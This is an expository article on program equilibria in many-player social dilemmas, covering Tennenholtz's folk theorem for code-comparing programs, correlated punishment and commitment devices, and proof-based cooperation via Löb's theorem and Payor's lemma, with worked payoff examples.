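# Program equilibria in many-player public goods and social dilemma games

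## Group dilemmas and programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs and then outputs an action for its owner. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no single player could gain by submitting a different one. Interest in the idea comes mostly from social dilemmas, in which each person does better by holding back, but everyone would be better off if all of them contributed. When two players face such a dilemma only once, ordinary game theory predicts that neither will cooperate, but programs that read each other can cooperate in equilibrium. Many dilemmas involve more than two parties, such as the boats in a fishing fleet or the signatories of a climate treaty, and the two-player reasoning doesn't simply carry over to them.

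The model is abstract, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions possible applications to AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts (programs that execute agreements automatically, typically on a blockchain), and human institutions whose inner workings outsiders can see.

### Four group dilemmas

In game theory, one action dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only her own choice.

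In the n-player prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. When k of the other players cooperate, a cooperator receives C(k) and a defector receives D(k). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if D(k) is larger than C(k) for every k, so that defection dominates, and C(n − 1) is larger than D(0), so that everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Usually both payoffs also rise with k.

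In the linear public goods game, players choose how much to contribute instead of whether to contribute. Each of the n players has an endowment e and puts some part c of it into a common pot. Everyone receives m times the total in the pot, whether or not they contributed, so a player who gives c ends with e − c + m × (total contributions). The game is a dilemma when m is between 1/n and 1. Giving nothing is then the dominant strategy, because each unit a player gives returns only m units to her, which is less than one, even though it returns mn units to the group, which is more than one.

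The threshold public goods game models goods that are worthless unless enough people contribute, such as a bridge. In its simplest form, each of n players either pays a cost c or doesn't, and if at least t players pay, everyone receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. A player's payoff is b if the group reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, minus c if she paid. Defection is not a dominant strategy, because a player who expects exactly t − 1 others to pay does better by paying too. If she expects any other number of them to pay, her payment doesn't affect whether the group reaches the threshold, so she does better by not paying. When t is at least 2, the game therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody pays and others in which exactly t players pay, and part of the difficulty is settling which players will pay.

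In the commons game, players take from a shared resource, and each unit yields less as the total take grows. Under one standard rule, a player who takes x earns x × (a − X), where X is the total take. Suppose three players share a resource with a = 12. If each takes 2, each earns 2 × 6 = 12. But if the other two each take 2, a player does best by taking 4, which earns her 4 × 4 = 16 and cuts the others to 8 each. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone takes 3 and earns 9. No level of taking dominates, because the best amount depends on what the others take, but the players still end up worse off than if each had taken 2.

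### The running example

The running example is an n-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 1 for every cooperator, including herself, and another 2 if she defects.

Suppose k of the other players cooperate. If she also cooperates, there are k + 1 cooperators and she gets k + 1. If she defects, she gets k from the others' cooperation plus her 2, for a total of k + 2. Defecting gains her exactly 1 whatever k is, so it dominates cooperating. It also lowers the payoff of each of the other n − 1 players by 1.

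| Outcome | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 3 each | 5 each |
| One player defects | defector 4, the others 2 each | defector 6, the others 4 each |
| Everyone defects | 2 each | 2 each |

A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the size of the group, but the gap between universal cooperation and universal defection grows from 1 per player in a group of three to 3 per player in a group of five. With two players, both outcomes give each player 2, so the example needs at least three. The game is also a linear public goods game in which each player has an endowment of 2, contributes all or nothing, and receives half of the pot.

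### The program that cooperates with its own copy

The two-player case is easiest to see with the payoffs that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Defection dominates here too. Each player would like to say "I will cooperate if you will", but two such promises wait on each other, and nothing in them settles what either player does. A program that compares texts gets around the circle:

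*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, the remaining copy defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two copies are a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

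The dominance argument for defection compares two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. It doesn't carry over to the program game, where a player chooses a program and the opponent's action can depend on its text. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because no program earns more than 1 against an unconditional defector.

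The construction relies on the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, which *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces to John von Neumann. A program with no direct access to its own text would seem unable to store a full copy of itself, because storing the copy would make the program longer than the copy. Howard solved this by storing the instructions once as data and using them twice. His program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the stored lines written as instructions, and that the second part matches the same lines written as data. The program is 37 lines of BASIC.

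If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Cooper and colleagues allow richer programs and leave the payoffs undefined when the programs don't halt against each other.

### From Rapoport to Tennenholtz

The copy program has its roots in a 1966 argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. He suggested that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, and that each should therefore cooperate. The argument remains controversial because it is unclear why a player may treat the other's choice as tied to her own. The economist K. G. Binmore proposed studying players who can read a complete numerical description of each other's program, instead of simply assuming that both are rational. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point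 out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

R. P. McAfee devised a self-recognising program and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's article only when his own paper was about to go to print. Tennenholtz then named the equilibrium and gave it a general definition for any number of players. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Barasz and colleagues call the self-recognising program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique, which consists of its copies.

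Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma. He answered that a program could compare only the part of the opponent's code that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so two programs could differ in everything else and still count as a match. That seems a fair reply, but comparing text has a more practical weakness. Two programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves will defect against each other if one has a few extra spaces in a line. More generally, van der Hoek and colleagues note that many different texts can define the same program. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes two other families of programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than to its text. Some search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and others run the opponent's code.

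### How much the others can take away

The threat of defection keeps the copy program's partner cooperating. Game theorists measure how strong such a threat can be by the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as she can. In Howard's game it is 1. In the running example it is 2 for a group of any size, because the others hurt her most by defecting, and her best response is then to defect too.

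The minimax payoff can also be well below what players get in an ordinary equilibrium. In the commons game above, if two players take 6 each, the third can do no better than take nothing and earn 0, compared with 9 in the Nash equilibrium. The two punishers also earn nothing, but in a program equilibrium they never have to carry out the threat, and low minimax payoffs allow a wide range of agreements. Tennenholtz proved a general theorem for n players in which the threat of holding a deviator to the minimax payoff sustains the agreed outcome.

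### What a third player changes

Tennenholtz illustrates the two-player dilemma with two programmers who each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. With a third programmer, the disk space becomes a small public good, and it starts to matter whether a program picks one action for the whole group or a separate action towards each of the other players.

Howard imagined a tournament of separate two-player games among ten programs, five that always defect and five copy programs. Every program plays every other once. A copy program cooperates with the other four copy programs and defects against the five defectors, so it earns 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points. A defector earns 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Because each game has two players however many programs enter, two-player results apply to each pair, and a program can defect against one opponent without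 hurting anyone else.

The running example does not allow such selectivity. If one player in a group of five defects, she gets 6 and the others get 4 each. If one of those four then retaliates by defecting, the first defector drops to 5, but the three remaining cooperators drop to 3. The first defector would also have received 5 if everyone had cooperated, so one retaliator only cancels her gain, and at least two are needed to leave her worse off than under full cooperation.

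Larger groups thus raise difficulties that don't arise with two players. A program that has a single action for the whole group cannot reward some members while punishing others. A program that can target its punishment has to identify whom to punish, which may be unclear if one player defected only in response to another. Punishers may need to coordinate because none of them can do enough damage alone. A Nash equilibrium doesn't protect against several players switching programs together, since it covers only one player's change at a time. Finally, three programs that would cooperate in every pair may not cooperate as a group, because each has to respond to two texts at once.

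Cooper and colleagues devised a three-player game that combines contributions to the whole group with punishment aimed at one player. Players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 contributes nothing, but can take 3 from either player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, everyone gets 6.

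Player 2 can raise her payoff from 6 to 11 by defecting. If player 1 fines her or player 3 defects in response, but not both, she still gets 8. She falls below 6, to 5, only if both happen at the same time. But then players 2 and 3 are both defecting, and player 1 can't tell from their actions alone which of them started it. If player 1 fines player 3 by mistake, player 2 keeps her 11, and player 3, who defected only to punish her, gets 5.

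## Which outcomes code-comparing programs can sustain

In the three-player game with fines, player 1 can't tell from the actions of players 2 and 3 which of them defected first, but she could tell from their programs. If player 2 switches to a program that defects, and player 3's program defects only in response, then player 2's text is the only one that has changed. By comparing texts, player 1's program can fine player 2 while player 3's program defects, and player 2 ends up with 5 instead of 6.

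Tennenholtz showed that this method works in every game with finitely many players and actions. The payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing an action, either outright or at random, independently of the others. They are individually rational if every player gets at least her minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, where players punish a deviator in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs read each other before they act, so they can punish a deviation in the same round.

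### The program and the proof

All n players submit the same text. It begins with a table that lists, for each player, the action she takes under the agreement, which may be a randomised one. For each player j, the table also lists what every other player does to punish j, and these actions together hold j to her minimax payoff. With three players the table has nine entries, three for the agreement and six for punishments. The rest of the text is a set of instructions:

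1. If player 1's program differs from this one, play the owner's part in punishing player 1 and stop.
2. Otherwise, make the same check for player 2, then player 3, and so on up to player n.
3. If no program differs, play the owner's part in the agreement.

Each program has access to its owner's number, so one text can produce a different action for each player.

If everyone submits this text, all the comparisons succeed and the players carry out the agreement. If player j alone submits something else, the other n − 1 texts still match one another, so each of those programs finds exactly one mismatch, at player j, and plays its part in punishing her. Against those punishments, no action earns her more than her minimax payoff, and the agreement already gave her at least that much. The same holds for every player, so the programs are in equilibrium.

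The other half of the theorem is that no program equilibrium gives a player less than her minimax payoff. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, point out that Tennenholtz's argument doesn't prove this. In his programming language, the missing step is easy to supply. A program there can test only whether two texts are the same, so the other programs react identically to every text that matches none of theirs. A player can submit an unused text that plays the best reply to that reaction, which earns her at least her minimax payoff. This argument fails in a richer language, where the other programs might analyse her text and tailor the punishment to it.

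If two players deviate from the agreed program, Tennenholtz's code punishes the lower-numbered player. The rule in Peters and Szentes punishes only when exactly one player has deviated, and otherwise carries out the agreement. Both rules give a Nash equilibrium, because that definition considers only one player's deviation at a time. The choice between them matters when players deviate together or when program texts differ by accident.

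The programs always halt because none of them runs another. Each makes at most n − 1 comparisons, and every branch of the code ends in an action. A player who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the game, so she can't profit by breaking the rules. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* instead allows general programs but discounts payoffs according to the computing time used.

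### Full cooperation and permanent free riders

In the running example, every punishment entry in the table is "defect". In a group of three, a player who switches programs therefore faces two defectors and gets at most 2, the minimax payoff. Full cooperation gives each player 3, so the group can sustain it.

But the group can also sustain an agreement in which player 1 defects while players 2 and 3 cooperate, for payoffs of 4, 2 and 2. If player 2 changes her program, the other two defect and she gets at most the 2 she already had, so she gains nothing by leaving, though she wouldn't lose anything either. Player 1 is a permanent free rider, and the threat that keeps the others cooperating is the same one that would support full cooperation.

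In a group of five there can be up to three free riders:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 0 | – | 2 | yes |

Agreements can also have players cooperate at random. If each player i cooperates with probability pᵢ, her expected payoff is the sum of everyone's probabilities plus 2(1 − pᵢ). This is at least 2 exactly when pᵢ is no larger than the sum of the other players' probabilities. For example, if player 1 cooperates half the time and players 2 and 3 always do, the expected payoffs are 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The agreement holds because all three are above 2.

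The range is wider in the commons game, where the minimax payoff is 0. The players can sustain an agreement in which one takes 6 units and earns 36 while the other two take and earn nothing. Those two would have earned 9 each in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, so program equilibria can leave some players worse off than they would be if players couldn't read each other's programs.

The theorem shows that a group can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that the players will settle on the same agreement. Suppose player 1 submits the text for the (4, 2, 2) agreement and the other two submit the text for full cooperation. The texts don't match, so everyone defects and each player gets 2. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both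 sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but a non-binding conversation beforehand would probably be enough. An earlier version of that work, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, mentions another possibility, a default agreement such as the individually rational one with the highest total payoff. In the running example that would be full cooperation, although the players would still have to know it was the default.

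### Punishers who toss separate coins

In the running example, punishers don't need to coordinate, since each one just defects. In other games the harshest punishment involves randomising, and with two or more punishers it matters whether they randomise separately or together.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 loses 1 if players 2 and 3 choose the same side and she chooses the other, and otherwise loses nothing. If players 2 and 3 each choose a fixed side, she can avoid any loss. If each tosses a fair coin, they both get heads a quarter of the time and both get tails a quarter of the time, so she loses 1 with probability 1/4 whichever side she picks.

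Players 2 and 3 can't do better than that by tossing separate coins. If they choose heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's chance of losing is (1 − p)(1 − q) when she picks heads and pq when she picks tails. The product of these chances is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. But if players 2 and 3 both follow a single coin that player 1 can't see, she loses half the time. She can keep her chance of losing from going above half by tossing a coin of her own.

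The folk theorems differ in which of these punishments they allow:

| How players 2 and 3 punish | Player 1's minimax payoff | Where this minimax appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sides | 0 | Peters and Szentes, in their theorem for non-random actions |
| Separate coins | −1/4 | Tennenholtz |
| One coin hidden from player 1 | −1/2 | Kalai and colleagues, in a remark on n players |

Programs in Tennenholtz's model therefore cannot sustain an agreement in which player 1 loses 0.4 on average, but they could if the punishers shared a hidden coin. With two players there is only one punisher, so separate and joint randomising are equivalent.

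The punishers can't use shared randomness, a random sequence that all the programs can read, as their coin, because the deviator's program can read it too. In the version that Cooper and colleagues use for their folk theorem on simulating programs, every program receives the shared sequence and a private one. If players 2 and 3 follow the shared sequence, player 1's program can look up which side they will choose and choose it as well. They do better to use their private sequences, which holds her to −1/4.

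Shared randomness widens the range of possible agreements. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two players who each either fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. If they randomise separately, the best equal payoff they can reach is 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability 5/8. With a shared coin to decide which of them fights, each gets 5 on average. A group in a threshold public goods game could similarly use shared randomness to choose who contributes.

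Programs that can analyse each other could punish player 1 without tossing a coin. If players 2 and 3 could work out from player 1's text how likely she was to choose each side, both could pick the side she was less likely to choose, and she would lose at least half the time. Tennenholtz's language excludes this because his programs can only check whether texts are equal.

### Voluntary commitments and contracts about contracts

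Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices, which include programs. A device chooses its owner's action in response to the other player's device. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can instead play the original game without committing. The other player's device can't respond to the action she then picks, so she can secure at least her minimax payoff.

Their two players can randomize jointly without an outside coin. Each player submits a device that names an agreed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same lottery, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. As long as one player draws her number uniformly at random, this fractional part is uniformly random whatever number the other submits, so neither can rig the draw. If the devices name different lotteries, both players use their fallback actions, which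 in equilibrium they draw from their minimax strategies. This lets the two players in the fighting game get 5 each.

The proof covers only two players. For larger groups, the 2010 paper briefly remarks that the same technique works if the punishers can correlate, by jointly controlling the punishment as they would the lottery. The earlier version leaves open whether the punishers can correlate secretly, and whether every device is visible to all the others or a coalition can have devices that only its own members' devices see. In the coin game, players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to −1/2 only if her device can't react to the numbers they combine, so the extension to groups depends on an assumption about what each device can see.

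Peters and Szentes prove their theorem for any number of players. Each player has her own contract rather than a shared text, and each contract checks the others against a stored list of what they should be. Storing the contracts in full would be circular, since each would have to contain all the others. The solution resembles the way Howard's program stores its own instructions. Each player's contract starts as a template with blanks, and every template has a code number. The players fill in the blanks with the code numbers of all the templates. To check player k, a contract takes her template, fills in its blanks with the same numbers, and compares the result with what she submitted.

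These models assume that the players know each other's payoffs, but in a public goods problem people often don't know how much the others value the good. Peters and Szentes explain that the minimax payoff then has no simple counterpart, and that a player's choice of contract can reveal what she knows. In the published version (2012), they find that contracts in general sustain fewer outcomes under private information than a central designer could. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, credit Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) with extending the analysis of conditional commitments to games with private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that conditionally reveal private information, and gives sufficient conditions for an efficient outcome.

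### One changed comment

All of Tennenholtz's equilibria require the players to submit exactly the same text, so, like the copy program, they fail if the programs differ even trivially in wording. Cooper and colleagues suggest that another community might produce a slightly different version, and Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

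In a group, a difference in one player's text hurts the other players too. Suppose five players in the running example submit Tennenholtz's program for full cooperation, but one of them has changed a comment, a note that doesn't affect what the code does. The other four programs each find a mismatch and defect. The altered program finds four mismatches and also defects, so everyone gets 2 instead of 5. In Howard's tournament of pairwise games, the four matching programs would still have cooperated with each other.

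The rule for several mismatches, which made no difference to the equilibrium, now decides the outcome. Compare Tennenholtz's program with a version that follows the rule of Peters and Szentes and punishes only when exactly one text differs from its own:

| Texts in a group of five | Punish at any mismatch | Punish only if exactly one text differs |
|---|---|---|
| One player has changed a comment | 2 each | 1 for her, 3 for each of the others |
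| Two communities, of three and two players | 2 each | 5 each |
| Five different versions | 2 each | 5 each |

Under the lenient rule, a player who has changed a comment in her program gets less than her minimax payoff, because the other four programs defect while hers finds four mismatches and cooperates. With two communities or five versions, all five programs cooperate, but this is not an equilibrium. Every program already finds at least two mismatches, so a player who switches to unconditional defection goes unpunished and gets 6 instead of 5.

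A group that can talk beforehand can avoid these problems by agreeing on a text and copying it exactly. Programs written independently would have to recognise each other despite differences in wording. The contracts of Peters and Szentes can do this because they may use any condition definable by a finite formula of arithmetic, including whether two contracts describe the same function. Ordinary programs can't always check such conditions. Peters and Szentes note that no program can cooperate with every program equivalent to itself and defect against all others.

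## Groups that cooperate by proof

Proof-based programs can cooperate even when their code is written differently, because they act on what they can formally prove about the other programs' behaviour. The simplest such program for a group is the unanimity program, which cooperates if it proves that all the others cooperate and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues studied the two-player version, called FairBot.

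Unanimity programs cooperate with each other in groups of any size, although this looks circular. Each one needs a proof that the others will cooperate, but what the others do depends on what they can prove about it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about a two-player version. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would defect. The two programs cooperate for a reason that also applies to larger groups.

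### Löb's theorem

The programs reason in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so the system can prove facts about both. The notation ⊢X means that the system proves X, and □X is the statement, inside the system, that X has a proof. Two rules govern □. First, if ⊢X, then ⊢□X, because the system can check the proof of X. Second, if X → Y and X both have proofs, so does Y.

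It is tempting to add a third rule, □X → X, on the grounds that whatever the system proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

*Löb's theorem: if ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.*

By Löb's theorem, if a system proves that a proof of X would make X true, then it proves X. Unanimity programs can use this result to cooperate, though logicians usually read it as a limit on how far a system can prove its own soundness.

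Let Aᵢ be the statement that player i cooperates, and let E be the statement that everyone does. Assume that all the programs use the same proof system, and suppose that E has a proof.

1. E implies that each player cooperates, so each of those statements has a proof too.
2. For every player i, there is therefore a proof that all the others cooperate.
3. Player i's program looks for exactly that proof and cooperates if it finds one.
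4. The same goes for every player, so E is true.

The system can carry out these steps itself because they use only the programs' instructions, so ⊢ □E → E. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ E. Every program therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The argument works for any n, and the programs' texts don't have to match. In the running example, five players with five different versions of the unanimity program get 5 each. This is also an equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the others can't prove that she cooperates, because the system proves only true statements. They all defect, and she gets 2 instead of 5.

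Löb's theorem avoids an endless chain of programs proving things about each other by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let E be the statement "everyone cooperates" and, following the outline that Critch and colleagues give, let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then E". If Ψ had a proof, the system could also prove that Ψ has one, and so could prove E. Since □E → E, E would then be true. So if Ψ has a proof, E is true, which is what Ψ states. The system has therefore proved Ψ, and it can also prove that Ψ has a proof, so E follows.

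### Payor's lemma and the group theorem

In 2023, Andrew Critch published another route to group cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

*Payor's lemma: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.*

For a group, x is the statement E. One can read □E → E as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone really does. The lemma applies to a group that cooperates once it has a proof of its own trustworthiness. Its proof has six lines:

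1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, because if x is true then anything implies it.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This comes from applying the two rules for □ to line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, so the system can prove that it has one.
6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The earlier argument needed Löb's theorem at line 4. Payor instead feeds line 4 back into the assumption, so the proof doesn't need the sentence Ψ.

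In Critch's group theorem, each member may have her own proof system, as long as it extends Peano Arithmetic. Write □ᵢX if member i's system proves X, and □_E X if every member's system does. The condition for member i is

⊢ □ᵢ(□_E E → E) → Aᵢ

Each member cooperates if her own system proves that if every member's system proves E, then everyone cooperates. Suppose that all the members' systems prove □_E E → E. Then each member's condition is met, so they all cooperate and E is true. This gives ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma with □_E in place of □, so ⊢ E. Critch states the theorem for three members, but the same steps work for any number.

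The members can use different systems because □_E follows the same two rules as □. Every extension of Peano Arithmetic proves whatever Peano Arithmetic proves, and if every system proves both X → Y and X, then every system proves Y.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for his approach and about 18 for one based on Löb's theorem, but the longer count includes the proof of the theorem, so most of the saving disappears if we take the theorem as given. The Löb-based approach can also work for unanimity programs that use different proof systems. If those systems all extend Peano Arithmetic, the programs can run the Löb argument inside Peano Arithmetic, and every member's system contains the resulting proof.

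If the members share a proof system, the two approaches lead to the same behaviour. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) explains that □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent when □ means provability. A member who cooperates exactly when Critch's condition is met therefore cooperates exactly when she can prove that everyone does. *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) makes the same point for two players, where Payor's cooperation condition defines the original FairBot. So the lemma doesn't create cooperation where unanimity programs would have failed, but its proof needs weaker rules, which might still hold when probabilities replace proofs.

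### When one member always defects

Suppose player 3 in a group of three always defects, while players 1 and 2 share a proof system and cooperate only under Critch's condition. Their system can prove from player 3's code that E is false, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved E. For this group, □E → E therefore means that E has no proof, and hence that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so players 1 and 2 don't find the proof they need, and they defect.

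This works, oddly, because "if P then Q" counts as true in logic whenever P is false. A member would therefore cooperate if she could prove that no argument for everyone's cooperation exists. A commenter on Critch's post objected that this property seems selfless and self-destructive, and asked why anyone would adopt it.

Payor replied that the situation can't arise. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system never proves that a statement has no proof of any length. He conceded that the construction might work only because two oddities cancel out, but he still trusted the underlying idea, which is to cooperate if choosing to do so leads to a good outcome.

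His reply holds when the members share a proof system but can fail otherwise. Suppose player 1 uses Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other two members use plain Peano Arithmetic. A proof of E in every member's system would include one in plain Peano Arithmetic. Since player 3 still always defects, that proof would make Peano Arithmetic inconsistent, which player 1's extra axiom rules out. Her system therefore proves that E is not provable in every member's system, which makes the condition □_E E → E true, and she cooperates. Player 2's system can't prove this, so player 2 defects. In the running example, player 1 gets 1, which is below her minimax payoff, and the other two get 3 each.

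The unanimity program doesn't have this weakness. To cooperate, player 1 would need a proof that player 3 cooperates, and no sound system can prove that. Members who use Critch's condition can protect themselves if they all search for proofs in the weakest of their systems, but then they are in effect sharing a single proof system.

Gödel's theorem also implies that players 1 and 2 can't prove that they will punish a defector, even though they will. They defect because their search for a proof fails, and proving that it fails would require proving the system consistent. In the two-player case, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) has to assume consistency to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector. A program that cooperates only after proving that the others would punish defection therefore needs a stronger system than the one the others use.

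### Working out behaviour rank by rank

Finding these proofs by hand is laborious, but Barasz and colleagues gave a mechanical procedure for working out what the programs do. It evaluates all the programs at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on. It always finishes, even though the programs it describes have unlimited time to search for proofs.

At rank 0, every claim of the form □X counts as true. At each higher rank, □X is true if X held at all the lower ranks. The claims that are true at a given rank determine each program's action there. After finitely many ranks the actions stop changing, and these final actions are the ones the programs actually take. Rank 0 resembles an inconsistent system, which proves everything, so the actions there aren't a prediction of what the programs do.

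For three unanimity programs, player 1 cooperates if □(A₂ and A₃), and the other two have matching conditions. The table gives the actions of players 1, 2 and 3 in order, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Rank | All three are unanimity programs | Player 3 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C, C | C, C, D |
| 1 | C, C, C | D, D, D |
| 2 | C, C, C | D, D, D |
| Later ranks | C, C, C | D, D, D |

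If all three are unanimity programs, they all cooperate at rank 0 because every provability claim counts as true there. At rank 1, the claim that the others provably cooperate is true for each program because the others cooperated at rank 0. The same reasoning applies at every later rank, so the programs cooperate.

If player 3 always defects, players 1 and 2 still cooperate at rank 0. But a claim that is false at one rank can't be proved at any higher rank. Player 1's claim that both others cooperate is false at rank 0, so from rank 1 onwards she can't prove it, and she defects. Player 2 defects for the same reason.

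At rank 0, whatever the programs are trying to prove counts as provable. As a result, a group of programs that each cooperate unless they prove that some other player defects will all defect, even though their rule seems more generous than the unanimity program's. The claim that someone else defects counts as provable at rank 0, so everyone defects there, which makes the claim true again at rank 1 and at every later rank. Critch and colleagues prove the two-player version of this result for programs with limited searches. They call the program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", and two copies of it defect against each other. Two copies of their DUPOC program, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", cooperate.

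*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses a related method for two players. It assumes that a program defects, then looks for a contradiction in a tree of possible situations, like a player imagining her opponent, then her opponent imagining her, and so on. The contradiction appears two levels down for programs built on Payor's condition, and four in the paper's argument for the original FairBot. Both conditions produce the same behaviour, but the argument for Payor's condition is easier to follow.

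### Searches that have to stop

So far the programs could search for ever, but a real program has to stop at some point and act. In Critch and colleagues' model, DUPOC with limit k checks whether any string of up to k characters is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if none is. Proof length now matters, since two programs might defect only because the shortest proof that they cooperate has k + 1 characters.

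Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem deals with this by treating all values of k together. Let p[k] be a statement that depends on k, such as "two copies of DUPOC with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some value, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. If f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

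The logarithm appears because one general proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k mostly means writing out that number, which takes about log k characters. Once k is large enough, the resulting proof fits within the length limit, so both copies of DUPOC find it and cooperate. The theorem assumes that the proof system can expand and check proofs efficiently.

Programs can cooperate by proof without being copies of each other. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and show that it cooperates with itself and with DUPOC. Suppose there is a proof of mutual cooperation with at most k/2 characters. Adding a few lines, with c characters in total, turns it into the proof that each program is looking for. If k is larger than 2c, the extended proof fits within k characters, so both programs would find it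 and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that they do cooperate.

These results are for pairs of programs. The same steps suggest that n unanimity programs would cooperate if their limits were high enough, since a short proof of E again needs only a few more lines to become a proof that all the others cooperate. But those lines may have to describe every member's program, so the necessary limit could rise with group size. A full theorem for groups would have to include how quickly it rises and how much the members' limits may differ.

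Checking every string in search of a proof takes time exponential in the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that programs can search in any order, so those that try the right proof first could finish in a fraction of a second. This is easiest if the designers know in advance which proof their programs will need. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether two copies of DUPOC can find the proof with a heuristic search on an ordinary computer, and how much the copies' implementations can differ.

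Limited searches also penalise code that is hard to analyse, because DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify in time. Suppose one member of a group of five always cooperates, but her code is so tangled that no short proof of this exists. The other four members, who run unanimity programs, then defect and get 3 each, while she gets 1. If her code is also a unanimity program, everyone defects and gets 2. One hard-to-analyse program can therefore stop the whole group from cooperating, which is one reason to consider programs that require only a quorum.

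Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the two-player theory more rigorous by specifying a particular proof system and verifying their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. They believe theirs is the first such treatment of programs with limited resources, and they mention an earlier formalisation by Berns (2026) that covers unlimited searches.

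Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC turns it into CUPOD. In the proof system Duclaux and colleagues use, the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

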